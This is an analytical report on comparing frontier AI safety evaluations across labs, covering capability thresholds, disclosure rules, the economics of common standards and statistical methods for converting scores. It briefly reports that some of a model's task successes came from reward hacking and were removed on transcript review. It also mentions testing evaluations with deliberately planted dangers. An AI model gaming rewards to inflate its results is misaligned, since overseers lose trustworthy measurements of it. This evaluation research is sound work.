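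The statistical rule needs more work. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky success cannot decide the matter. But the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once (about 0.25% for one success in ten attempts), so a single success would still decide it. Ten attempts can also miss a real ability, since a model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten. They could require a minimum success rate instead, but they avoided this because any particular figure would be harder to defend.

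The test also soon stopped distinguishing the leading models from one another, because several had completed it by July. Anterola and colleagues propose higher levels for models that find software flaws by themselves and for models that break into hardened targets unaided.

#### Automated AI research

The three labs' thresholds for automated research are easier to combine because they all refer to faster progress. Anthropic's requires AI progress at twice the usual rate, with automation as a plausible cause. OpenAI's requires progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Google DeepMind's requires progress to be "substantially accelerating".

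Let *r* be the usual amount of progress in a year. Doubling the rate of progress for a year adds (2*r* − *r*) × 1 = *r*. Progress at five times the usual rate for *m* months adds (5*r* − *r*) × *m*/12 = *mr*/3, which equals *r* when *m* = 3. The proposed floor is therefore progress at five times the usual rate or more, for at least three months.

Anterola and colleagues tested Mythos Preview against this floor, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

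| | Earlier model | Later model | Days between releases | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rate | Claude 3 Opus, 122 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 138 | 357 | 16.4 |
| Recent rate | Claude Opus 4.5, 145 | Mythos Preview, 161 | 134 | 43.6 |

They skipped Claude Opus 4.6 because it came out only two months before Mythos Preview. The recent rate was about 2.7 times the usual one, so the model didn't cross the floor.

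However, the two labs' thresholds are equivalent only when progress runs at five times the trend for exactly three months. If Anthropic's models improved at 2.7 times the usual rate for a year, they would satisfy the speed condition in Anthropic's threshold but would never reach the common floor. Anthropic could keep its stricter threshold and act earlier, but a floor gives labs no reason to stay above it. A lab that judges risk relative to competitors might be tempted to relax its threshold to match the floor.

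This part of the proposal comes closest to common reporting with different tests. Because the rule compares each lab with its own past, two labs could use different indexes, as long as each kept its index fixed and a point meant the same amount of progress at every level. Anthropic's version already uses a different selection of benchmarks from Epoch's. But a lab could lower its measured rate by delaying a release, so Anterola and colleagues suggest that outsiders may need to check models before they come out. The rule is also backward-looking, because a model can't have contributed to the progress that produced it.

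#### Biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues consider the three labs' lower thresholds for biological weapons close in meaning, but they propose no working floor because measurement is difficult. An attacker has to succeed at several stages in turn, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If a novice already had an 80% chance of getting through the planning stage, a perfect assistant for that stage would raise the overall chance by only a quarter. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, but physical obstacles or a lack of practical skill may still stop an attacker at other stages.

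Anthropic's uplift trials are the most relevant evidence because they cover most of the process. In one trial, help from Claude Opus 4.5 raised scores 1.97-fold, just below the warning level of 2 Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. But the trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so neither result may mean much. Outsiders also can't repeat the trials, and real attacks are too rare to check the estimates against. Similar wording has therefore not given the labs a common threshold.

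No one could yet enforce a common minimum standard either. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, penalises a lab for breaking its own framework, but not for failing to meet a standard shared with other labs.

### What evaluators should share and withhold

A common report also needs a rule about secrets, because a lab could otherwise leave any awkward field blank and cite security. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute proposed some principles for the Network in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department. Evaluators should share as much as they can, in proportion to the risk. At a minimum they should state:

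- the purpose of the evaluation and the kind of use it represents
- what they measured and how
- the exact model or system and its settings
- the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest

The post shows why uncertainty matters. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better. The item on conflicts of interest would address part of the worst omission that *Audit Cards* found.

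The institute also names three kinds of material that evaluators may have to withhold, and suggests what to publish instead. If a dataset contains dangerous knowledge, such as detailed answers about making weapons, evaluators can explain how they built and checked it, perhaps with invented examples. If a test uncovers a way around a model's safeguards, they can describe the work in general terms without giving attackers instructions. If published questions could end up in later models' training data, they can publish some and keep the rest private.

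The withheld questions then serve as a control. If a new model scores much better on the published questions than on similar withheld ones, it has probably learned from the published set. Evaluators disagree about how many to withhold. The institute thinks only withholding a large share would reduce the problem much, because labs can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

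How much an evaluator discloses should also depend on the audience. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes could see more sensitive material, and the developer might need every detail of a flaw to fix it. A government institute could therefore make some comparisons that the public could not.

Governments don't always meet this standard. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. But Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the document, the measurements or a start date. A tester who followed the Canadian principles could keep the questions secret but would still explain what the test measured and how.

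### Can reports be comparable if tests are not?

People who want common tests can accept all these rules and still object that readers won't be able to compare models. Suppose one lab reports 60% on 33 questions about planning an attack and another reports 45% on 60 questions about laboratory problems. Even if both labs describe their methods completely and treat refusals in the same way, a reader who understands both results still can't tell which model is more dangerous.

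Common scoring doesn't solve this. The Network's rule to use the same criteria and graders works when an evaluator gives several models the same questions. With different questions, labs can share only general conventions, such as how they count attempts and refusals. These would prevent the confusion between 20% and 67%, but they wouldn't make a planning question equivalent to a laboratory question. To compare scores on different questions, readers would need some tasks in common or a statistical method of converting the scores.

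Complete reports are still useful for decisions about a single model. A regulator could check whether the tester tried hard enough, whether the score is only a lower bound, and whether the result supports the lab's conclusion. A second evaluator could rerun the test. A customer choosing between two models would gain much less, and so would a lab checking whether its rivals are equally careful. Common reporting therefore addresses the complaint that labs' reports omit information much better than the complaint that their methods differ.

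People who want tests to differ have the opposite worry, that a common form will end up determining the tests. A form with fields for the number of questions, the average score and the human baseline suits a multiple-choice test, but not the 41 hours that Astra spent breaking into two versions of a browser. If regulators treat blank fields as a bad sign, a lab may prefer tests whose results fit the form. The Network warns of a similar effect from automated grading, which can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". The Canadian institute also worries that rigid formats could encourage gaming or hold back new methods. Neither gives an example of a lab dropping a useful test for this reason, so the effect is plausible but unproven.

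The work on thresholds shows how a common test could arise without anyone intending it. Anterola and colleagues set out to translate between the labs' own thresholds, but their cyber proposal ended up requiring one test, The Last Ones, with a fixed harness and token budget. They needed something outsiders could check, and this was the best public measure they found. A common threshold will often lead to a common test in this way, but a common list of facts to report need not.

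One way to avoid the problem is to make the common format purely descriptive, which puts little pressure on anyone's choice of test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) does this by avoiding rigid formats and adapting to the terms that different groups already use. But if each lab keeps its own vocabulary, readers still have to work out whether one lab's "novice" is another's "medium-skilled" actor.

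A better compromise would be a short compulsory section for every evaluation, with separate forms for question sets, agentic tasks, uplift studies and attacks on safeguards. The compulsory section could contain the five Canadian items, since every evaluation has a purpose, a method, a tested system, limits and a funder. In the specialised forms, a lab could mark a field "not applicable" if it gave a reason, as the STREAM checklist already allows for a missing human baseline. Someone outside the lab would have to judge those reasons, because otherwise labs could use "not applicable" to avoid harder answers.

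## What economics and other industries show about common standards

A short compulsory section would be a small burden on labs, because each could keep its own tests. A shared test would be a larger burden, since some labs would have to give up a better evaluation for one that makes results comparable across labs. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1980s, mostly in markets for telephones, computers and typewriters. They can say fairly precisely when compatibility is worth a loss of quality, but they have much less evidence on how often real markets reach the right outcome.

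### Why a format gains value as others adopt it

A product has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it or a compatible product. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes several sources of this effect. A telephone is more useful when more households have one, a popular computer attracts more software, and a popular car is easier to get repaired. An evaluation format could benefit in similar ways. Each lab that adopted it would give readers another set of results to compare, and evaluators would have more reason to learn it and write software for it.

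In Katz and Shapiro's model, a customer is willing to pay *r* + *v*(*y*) for a product. The product on its own is worth *r* to that customer, and *v*(*y*) is the extra value of belonging to a network of *y* users, with each additional user adding less than the last. If two firms' products are compatible, *y* counts both firms' customers rather than just one firm's. People have to buy before they know how large the network will be, so a firm can come to dominate simply because everyone expected it to.

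Firms don't always choose compatibility when society would gain from it. Katz and Shapiro find that, if compatibility has only a fixed cost, any move to full compatibility that raises the industry's profits also benefits society. But firms may reject other moves that would also benefit society, because they can't charge customers for all of the gain. Firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility because it would help smaller rivals catch up, while small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it would leave society worse off. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), who surveyed two decades of this research, also concluded that firms probably choose incompatibility too often.

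OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for common standards, although on this theory the leading labs should resist them. One reason may be that nobody buys an evaluation format, so a lab loses no customers directly by sharing one. Another may be that a leading lab expects the common format to resemble its own. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) explains that firms that all want compatibility may still fight over whose design to adopt. Firms also tend to favour standards for components that complement their own technology, and to leave room for differences where they have a technical lead. OpenAI's suggestion of its own Codex as a shared harness fits this pattern, although it doesn't prove a motive.

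Having several standards can also be useful, especially when users want different things. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of digital image formats, several of which survive because they balance picture quality against file size differently. According to *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (2017), a split can be inefficient when network effects are strong, users want similar things, and past investment makes later compatibility hard to achieve. Regulators in different countries mostly want the same facts about a model, while each lab's engineers have their own needs. A common format therefore makes more sense for what labs send to regulators than for what they use internally.

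### Six labs and one format

A small game with invented numbers shows how labs could fail to adopt a format that all of them would prefer. Six labs each choose between their own format and a common one. A lab's own format is worth 10 to it. The common format suits the lab less well and is worth 7, plus 1 for each other lab that uses it.

| Labs using the common format | Each of them gets | Each other lab gets | All six together |
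|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 60 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 57 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 56 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 57 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 5 | 11 | 10 | 65 |
| 6 | 12 | – | 72 |

If every lab adopts the common format, each gets 12, and a lab that left would get 10. If no lab adopts it, each gets 10, and a lab that adopted it alone would get 7. Both outcomes are stable, although every lab prefers the first. The tipping point is three other adopters, where a lab is indifferent between the formats. With fewer, it does better to keep its own format, and with more, it gains by switching.

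Gradual adoption would probably stall because the first labs to switch would be at a disadvantage. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, call this problem excess inertia. Early adopters bear most of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else, so a better standard may never catch on. Farrell and Saloner also describe the opposite problem, excess momentum, in which users move to a new standard too readily and strand those who stay with the old one.

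Inertia depends partly on what labs know about one another. In an earlier paper, *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Farrell and Saloner showed that firms with identical preferences and full information would not get stuck with a worse standard. If the six labs chose in turn and all knew the payoffs, the first could safely adopt the common format because it would foresee the others following. Firms can get stuck when they are unsure what the others want. Labs could reduce that uncertainty by each promising to adopt the format if at least four others do. A large customer could also reward early adopters. If a government purchasing rule of the kind Taylor proposes were worth more than 3 to each adopter, even the first lab would switch.

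Promises work only if labs gain from being comparable, and some may not. The companies that answered the Hiroshima questionnaire objected to any ranking of their reports. Suppose one lab expects to rank badly and loses 1 for each rival that readers can compare it with. The common format is then worth only 2 to that lab when the other five use it (7 − 5), so it would refuse to join no matter what the others promised.

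The table also leaves out regulators and the public. Suppose the common format is worth only 4 to a lab that uses it alone. If all six labs use it, each gets 9, compared with 10 under separate formats, so together they would rather keep their separate formats. But if outsiders gain 1 from every pair of labs they can compare, the 15 pairs bring the common format's total to 6 × 9 + 15 = 69, compared with 60 for separate formats. The labs would then reject a format that benefits society overall, as firms can in Katz and Shapiro's model.

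Outsiders also suffer if the common format makes tests less accurate. If weaker tests cost the public 3 per lab, through dangers that better ones would have caught, the total falls from 69 to 51 and separate formats are better. For *n* labs, a common format is worth adopting if

(*n* − 1)(*b* + *p*/2) > *d* + *h*

where *b* is what a lab gains from each other adopter, *p* is what the public gains from each comparable pair, *d* is the quality each lab gives up, and *h* is the harm to the public per lab from weaker tests. With six labs and *b* = *p* = 1, the left side is 7.5. With three labs it is only 3, so the benefits of compatibility are limited in an industry with few leading companies.

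A common reporting format and a common test differ mainly in *d* and *h*. Both are small for a reporting format because labs keep their own tests. For a common test, *h* could be very large, since a single missed danger might lead to a catastrophe, but it could also be negative if the common test were better than what some labs use now. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for frontier evaluations, so the formula can be used to identify what the two sides disagree about, but not to determine which is right.

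### Adding a converter

A converter lets people use incompatible products together without the makers having to agree on a standard. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software made for IBM's. Katz and Shapiro point out that any firm can veto a common standard by refusing to join, whereas one firm can build a converter alone. For evaluations, the converter would be a mapping from one lab's results to another's.

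In the six-lab game, suppose a mapping gives a lab half the benefit of compatibility with each of the other five but subtracts 1 from its payoff. A lab that keeps its own format then gets 10 + 2.5 − 1 = 11.5, whatever formats the others use. This is nearly as good as the 12 it would get from a common format, and no lab has to wait for the rest.

But the mapping also makes the common format harder to reach. A lab would now switch only if all five others already had, because joining only four others would give it 11. The labs may therefore settle for 11.5 each when they could have had 12. Farrell and Saloner (1992) likewise found in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* that the availability of converters can make matters worse. *Compatibility and Proprietary Standards* presents a more favourable model, in which two firms agree to supply converters cheaply unless network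 effects are very large. Both firms gain, and sometimes society does too.

Including the public's interest can favor either approach. If outsiders gain 1 from each fully comparable pair and half as much from a mapped pair, the common format produces a total of 87 (72 + 15) and the mapping 76.5 (69 + 7.5), a difference of 1.75 per lab. The mapping is the better choice if the common format's weaker tests harm the public by more than 1.75 per lab.

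The owner of a format can also obstruct conversion. Farrell and Simcoe recount that Atari built a converter so that its customers could play Nintendo games, and Nintendo blocked it by asserting its rights over a chip in each new game. Farrell and Saloner found more generally that a technology's only supplier may have an incentive to make conversion costly. A lab could similarly obstruct a mapping by withholding its questions or harness settings, possibly for good security reasons. Another option is to use two formats, much as shops accept several kinds of payment card. A lab could run both its own tests and a small common set, which would preserve quality but require more testing.

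### Do bad standards last?

People who want to wait for a better standard worry that an early one will be hard to replace. Economists call this lock-in, and their best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argues that the typewriter industry settled too soon on "the wrong system". Christopher Sholes, who designed the machine, had rearranged the keys so that its metal typebars would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Later designs avoided the jamming problem, and some had a more sensible layout, but by the mid-1890s manufacturers were moving to QWERTY anyway.

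David gives three reasons why QWERTY became the standard keyboard layout. First, typists' skills had to match employers' machines. Second, each QWERTY machine an employer bought gave typists more reason to learn the layout, which gave other employers more reason to buy it. Third, retraining typists cost more than changing keyboards, so it was profitable to adapt the machines to the typists. Similar forces could affect AI evaluation once regulators have trained staff, written guidance and collected years of results in one format.

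David's evidence that QWERTY was worse came partly from US Navy experiments in the 1940s with a rival layout patented by August Dvorak. The experiments suggested that retraining a typist on it would pay for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. *Typing Errors* (1996), their shorter account in Reason magazine, explains what was wrong with the Navy study.

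The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards, and their average speed rose 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY and gained only 28%. But the Navy's report measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to reduce the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who held the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

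In a later, better-controlled government study, ten typists switching to the Dvorak layout needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten typists of matched skill who kept practising on QWERTY. Other studies found differences of only a few per cent between the layouts, so there was little reason to pay for retraining.

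Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, add that QWERTY suited the machines of its time very well. Typebars were most likely to jam when neighbouring ones struck in quick succession. In the roughly 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, consecutive letters fall on neighbouring typebars 146 times with QWERTY, but would have done so 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. Galbraith and Kay conclude that the design was neither an accident nor inferior. But QWERTY outlasted the machines it suited, and a standard for AI evaluations could likewise be well designed for this year's models and remain in use for quite different ones.

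Laboratory experiments on lock-in give mixed results. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had people choose between two competing platforms in 60 runs of a simulated market. According to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), the participants never got stuck on the worse platform, even when it had a substantial head start. Heggedal and Helland (2012) repeated the experiment and got the same result, but it disappeared when they raised some of the payoffs for combinations of choices that players would not normally settle on. HKUST (2010), Hossain's university, therefore went too far in concluding from the original study that the market always goes to the better platform.

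The evidence suggests that lock-in can happen but that a much better alternative often wins. This is less reassuring for safety tests than for keyboards, because it is harder to tell which test is better. Typewriter companies held public speed contests, and an employer could time a typist. The worst error in a safety test is passing a dangerous model, and nobody may notice the error until the model does harm.

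It also matters how binding a standard is. AI companies stopped reporting MMLU when it no longer distinguished their models, but only lawmakers can remove California's computation threshold from the statute. Farrell and Simcoe think governments can set standards with little controversy when coordination brings large gains and there is little room for innovation, as with which side of the road people drive on. AI evaluation may meet the first condition but clearly not the second. Farrell and Simcoe also mention a model by Cabral and Kretschmer in which a government may do best to prolong the competition while people learn more, if settling on the worse technology would cause large losses.

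### What three industries made common

Accounting, medicines and cars each faced a version of the labs' choice, and researchers have since measured some of the results.

| | What became common | What stayed different |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | International rules for company accounts, compulsory for listed groups in the European Union from 2005 | American rules, and how strictly each country enforces its rules |
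| Medicines | The structure of the scientific part of an application to sell a drug | Regional paperwork, each regulator's analysis and its decision |
| Cars | The aim of protecting people in a crash | The American and European crash tests, and the rules for mirrors and headlamps |

#### Accounting

The international accounting rules, known as IFRS, resemble a common method more than a common form, because they determine how a company calculates its profit as well as how it presents the figure. In *Mandatory IFRS Reporting around the World*, Daske, Hail and colleagues (2008) studied companies in 26 countries that made the rules compulsory. The companies' shares became easier to trade around the time of the change, which suggests that investors trusted the accounts more or found them easier to use. But the benefits appeared only where companies had reasons to be open and the legal system enforced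 the rules.

Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013) found in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* that the improvement in trading was concentrated in five European countries that tightened their checks on company accounts at about the time they adopted IFRS. Trading improved by a similar amount for companies that faced the tighter checks but did not switch to IFRS at the same time. The common rules alone therefore seem to have done little for trading. A common form for evaluations may likewise bring little benefit if nobody checks what labs report on it.

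The United States instead required foreign companies listed there to reconcile their accounts to American rules by restating their profit and shareholders' equity and explaining the differences. In November 2007 the US Securities and Exchange Commission dropped this requirement for companies that followed the full international rules. Henry, Lin and Yang (2009) compared the two sets of figures for European companies and found that the gap narrowed between 2004 and 2006 but didn't close.

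*Does Eliminating the Form 20-F Reconciliation from IFRS to U.S. GAAP Have Capital Market Consequences?* (Kim, Li and Li, 2012) found no evidence that the companies' shares became harder to trade or that investors demanded a higher return, although critics had feared that investors would lose useful information. Two good formats can apparently coexist without an official method of converting between them once they are similar and readers know both.

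Both sets of accounting rules produce a profit figure in money, and outside auditors check it. Labs' evaluations do not yet have a common unit for scores on, for example, a virology test and a hacking test, and many have no auditor.

Accounting also changes far more slowly than AI. The American and international rule-makers began a joint project on leases in 2006 and published their new rules in 2016, and large companies had to apply them from 2019. The two versions still differed. In AI, the number of models that had completed UK AISI's simulated network attack rose from zero to four in about four months. A common standard could probably keep the same definitions and reporting rules for several years, but not the same tasks.

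#### Medicines

Drug companies used to assemble a different application for each regulator. In 2000 the authorities and drug industries of Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on the Common Technical Document, which Europe and Japan made compulsory in 2003. The first of its five modules contains regional documents such as forms and proposed labels. The other four cover summaries, product quality, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical trials. A company can therefore send much the same scientific material to several regulators, which spares it some of the duplication that AI labs now face under different laws.

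The common format left each regulator free to reach its own decision. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2020) examined European and American decisions on 107 new drug applications. The two agencies agreed on approval in 91% of cases in their first decisions and 98% in their final decisions. When they disagreed, they had usually drawn different conclusions from the same data about how well the drug worked, or had received different clinical data.

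This doesn't show that the format caused the agreement, because the agencies also share guidelines on how to run trials, and both are looking for drugs that work. The study does show that regulators with a common format can still disagree, and that they can trace a disagreement to the evidence or to its interpretation. When OpenAI's experts and Irregular reached different results on hardened targets, a reader couldn't tell which of the two explained the difference.

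Drug applications are the best model for combining a common reporting format with different tests. Each drug needs its own trials, but every application presents them in the same place and order. However, drug regulators can demand missing data and refuse approval, while many frontier model reports are voluntary. A drug also stays the same during a review that may take a year, while a lab may replace its model in that time. Even the format changes slowly. Regulators agreed on version 4.0 of its electronic form in 2015, but the American regulator began to accept it only in 2024.

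#### Cars

The United States and Europe never agreed on one set of crash rules for cars. In the main frontal tests, American rules required a car to hit a rigid barrier with its full width, while European rules required it to hit a deformable barrier with part of its front. American rules also required tests with unbelted dummies and a minimum roof strength. A manufacturer selling one model in both markets often had to modify it and test it twice.

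During trade talks in the 2010s, car makers wanted the EU and the US to accept cars that met each other's rules. An American industry group paid for a study of whether the cars were equally safe. In *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles*, Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2015) used records of real crashes to estimate the risk of serious injury in each region's cars. They then estimated how each region's cars would perform in the other region's mix of crashes.

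A study comparing cars built to European and American safety standards could not show that the two groups were equally safe. European cars had a lower risk of serious injury in frontal and side crashes, and American cars had a lower risk in rollovers. European mirrors were better at preventing lane-change crashes, while American headlamps made pedestrians easier to see. The rules can't be held responsible for every difference, because roads, drivers and crash records also differed. But the study gave regulators good reason not to treat the two standards as interchangeable just because both aim to protect passengers.

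The result supports both sides of the argument about AI evaluations. Each standard had strengths that the other lacked, so choosing either one early might have sacrificed some protection. But the strengths of one standard did not automatically carry over to the other, so car buyers in each market missed some of the advantages available in the other market. A standard that combined the better parts of each might have beaten both, just as a company that copied the best parts of its peers' safety frameworks would score far higher than the median.

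Researchers could find these differences because cars crash often enough to show which designs protect people. Frontier AI has produced some serious incidents but no series of catastrophes from which to estimate how well each lab's tests work. By the time researchers had collected enough incidents, most of the models involved would be obsolete. Researchers would instead have to test the evaluations directly, for example by running them on models with deliberately planted dangers.

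## What it costs to translate results between formats

In the six-lab game, a mapping reduced each lab's payoff by 1, but that figure was invented. The real figure depends on what a lab has to translate. Working out what a model would have scored on another lab's test usually requires collecting new data, and for some pairs of tests no data would be enough. Rewriting a safety report for a second government mostly means matching one set of headings to another, so it should take much less work.

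### From one attempt to ten

Even a difference in the number of attempts can make a score impossible to convert. If a model solves 20% of tasks at a lab that allows one attempt at each, it could score anywhere from 20% to 89.3% on the same tasks at a lab that allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds.

Let *p* be the chance that the model solves a task in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability that it solves the task at least once in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The first lab's score shows only that *p* averages 20% over all the tasks, but the ten-attempt score depends on how *p* varies from task to task.

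The score is lowest, at 20%, when the model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, so nine more attempts change nothing. It can't fall below that, because an extra attempt never takes away a success. The score is highest, at 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89.3%, when the model has the same 20% chance on every task. The chance of at least one success rises faster with *p* when *p* is small, so shifting some of the model's chances from easier tasks to harder ones raises the score until every task is equally hard.

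| Chance of solving a task in one attempt | Tasks solved in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 20% on every task | 89.3% |
| 40% on half the tasks, none on the rest | 49.7% |
| 80% on a quarter of the tasks, none on the rest | 25.0% |
| 100% on a fifth of the tasks, none on the rest | 20.0% |

Converting in the other direction is just as uncertain. A score of 50% within ten attempts could correspond to a single-attempt score anywhere from 6.7% to 50%. The single-attempt and ten-attempt scores both matter for safety because some attackers can retry unnoticed and others would be caught after the first failure.

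Labs could solve this problem with little effort by publishing the number of successes on every task. For example, if a model succeeded in two of ten attempts at a task, 56 of the 252 ways to choose five of those attempts contain no success. The model would therefore solve the task within five attempts with probability 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Averaging this figure over all the tasks gives the five-attempt score. The method only works for fewer attempts than the lab made, so readers can't use it if the lab made only one attempt per task.

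### Which differences need a new test run

Several results from earlier sections show how much a single choice by the tester can change an evaluation's outcome, and what a reader would need to undo that change.

| What changed | Effect on the result | What a conversion needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals counted as correct answers | GPT-6 Astra rose from 63% to 90% on laboratory questions | The number of refusals |
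| No credit for partial progress | Kimi K3 would have fallen from 32% to zero on ExploitBench | The milestones reached on each task |
| Successes by reward hacking removed | GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to six | A review of the model's transcripts |
| Token limit raised from 10 million to 100 million | Performance on UK AISI's simulated attacks rose by up to 59% | Results recorded at several points in a long run |
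| Every correct answer required, not just one | o3 fell from 59% to 44% on virology | A new test run |

These effects come from different tests, so they can't be combined into a general correction factor. But some are large compared with the differences between models. Changing how refusals were handled moved Astra's score by 27 points, three times the gap between o1 and o3 on the harder version of the virology test.

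A lab can handle most of these differences with records it already has. A run of 100 million tokens includes the first 10 million, so a lab could report how far the model had got at each point, and a reader could compare two labs at the largest budget both covered. The comparison would be slightly unfair if a model adjusted its pace to the token limit.

Scores on the virology test are harder to convert. OpenAI's o1 and o3 tied in the easier format but were nine points apart in the harder one, so no rule could convert both models' scores correctly from the easier format alone. Chance may explain part of the gap, but the two formats still seem to measure somewhat different things, even though both cover virology troubleshooting.

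A different harness also requires a new run, because the harness's effect depends on the model. OpenAI could not, for example, use GPT-5.5's gain from a better harness to adjust a rival's score. To compare two models properly, a tester would have to run both in each harness.

### Putting two tests on one scale

Labs that use different tasks need something in common to link their results, such as a set of anchor tasks that every lab runs in the same way alongside its own test. In the earlier example, one lab reports 60% on questions about planning an attack, and another reports 45% on questions about laboratory problems. Suppose the first lab's model, A, scores 30% on the anchor tasks, and the second lab's model, B, scores 50%.

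Item response theory can turn these four scores into a comparison. Test designers use it to compare people who sat different exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty *b*, and in its simplest form assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − *b*))

A model therefore has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Equivalently, θ − *b* is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat all tasks within each test as equally hard and set the anchors' difficulty to 0.

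Model A scored 30% on the anchors, which corresponds to log-odds of −0.85, so its ability is −0.85. Its 60% on the first lab's test corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, so that test has a difficulty of −0.85 − 0.41, or about −1.25. Model B has an ability of 0, and its 45% on the second lab's test gives that test a difficulty of 0.20. Each model's missing score can then be calculated from its ability and the difficulty of the test it did not take.

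| | Anchor tasks | First lab's test | Second lab's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 60% | 26% (estimated) |
| Model B | 50% | 78% (estimated) | 45% |

Model A had the higher published score but is the weaker model on this scale, because the first lab's test was much easier. A full analysis would estimate each task's difficulty and often how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. These estimates would require question-by-question results from many models.

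The precision of the estimate depends on the number of anchor tasks. With 20 anchors, the 20-point gap between A and B has a 95% margin of error of about 30 points, so B might not be stronger. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 180 anchors, or somewhat fewer if the same tasks tend to be hard for both models. Running 180 multiple-choice questions costs very little. But The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated network attack, allows 100 million tokens per attempt. If 180 anchors were that long, a single attempt at each could use 18 billion tokens per model, and someone would have to build all the simulations first. Anchors are therefore practical for tests of knowledge but much less so for tests of autonomous cyberattacks.

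Anchor tasks, like any other common test, also become less reliable with use. If labs train on them, a model will look stronger on the anchors than on other tasks, and the conversion will overstate its ability.

An alternative is to link tests through models that have taken more than one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses a wide collection of existing results to place many benchmarks on one scale. It estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, so readers can compare models that took different tests. The method doesn't use the models' release dates or the amount of computation developers used, yet the estimated capabilities rise in a straight line over time, which suggests that the scale measures a real feature of the models.

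Two sets of tests can't be linked if no model has taken tests from both. Labs could create this overlap without revealing their private questions if each ran the same reference model, such as one with downloadable weights, on its own tests and published the scores. In the example, a reference model that scored 50% on the first lab's test and 19% on the second's would show the same difference in difficulty as the anchor tasks did. The model would have to be strong enough to solve some tasks on each test, since a score of zero wouldn't show how hard the test was. Several reference models would be more reliable than one, because one model may be unusually good or bad at a particular subject.

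A measure of general capability can't show whether a model is dangerous in one field, because a model that is stronger overall may be worse at virology. Single numbers of this kind have still appeared in safety arguments, including Kaplan's case against a perplexity limit and the proposed common threshold for automated AI research.

Any single scale also assumes something about how tasks relate to underlying skills. *Position* (2025) argues that evaluators should ground their tests in a theory of capability and make this assumption explicit. In the example, the conversion treats planning an attack and solving laboratory problems as the same ability. If model A is good at planning and poor at laboratory work, and the anchors all test laboratory work, then A's results on the anchors are weak evidence of its planning ability. *Position* also warns that AI models are sensitive to small, harmless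 changes in their input, which makes theories designed for human test-takers less suitable. A task's difficulty, estimated with one prompt, may be wrong for another.

In February 2026 NIST published its own statistical guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It recommends generalized linear mixed models, a family of methods closely related to item response theory. These explain each answer partly by which AI model gave it and partly by which question it answered. An evaluator can then estimate how difficult each question is and how much of the variation in results comes from each source. For the attempts problem, these estimates would show whether a test is closer to the top or the bottom of the first table, so a reader could narrow the range between 20% and 89.3%.

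The NIST report analyzed 22 models on tests of graduate-level science, difficult reasoning and multilingual knowledge, according to Future Ethics' summary of the report, *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*. None of these tests measures a dangerous ability.

| Method | Data it needs | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per task | Attempts and successes for every task | Suits any test that a lab repeats |
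| Anchor tasks | Perhaps 180 short tasks, run in the same way by every lab | UK AISI has given several labs' models the same simulated attack, but that is only one task |
| Linking whole benchmarks | Overall scores, with enough models that took more than one test | General capability |
| NIST's mixed models | Results for each question, preferably from repeated runs | 22 models on three general benchmarks |

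Methods for linking scores exist, but the evidence for them comes mainly from general tests. Published results rarely include the data required to use them. Reuel and colleagues found that developers often leave out even the basic settings. If a common reporting format required success counts, token budgets and scores for a few reference models, outsiders could attempt many conversions, and labs could keep their own tests.

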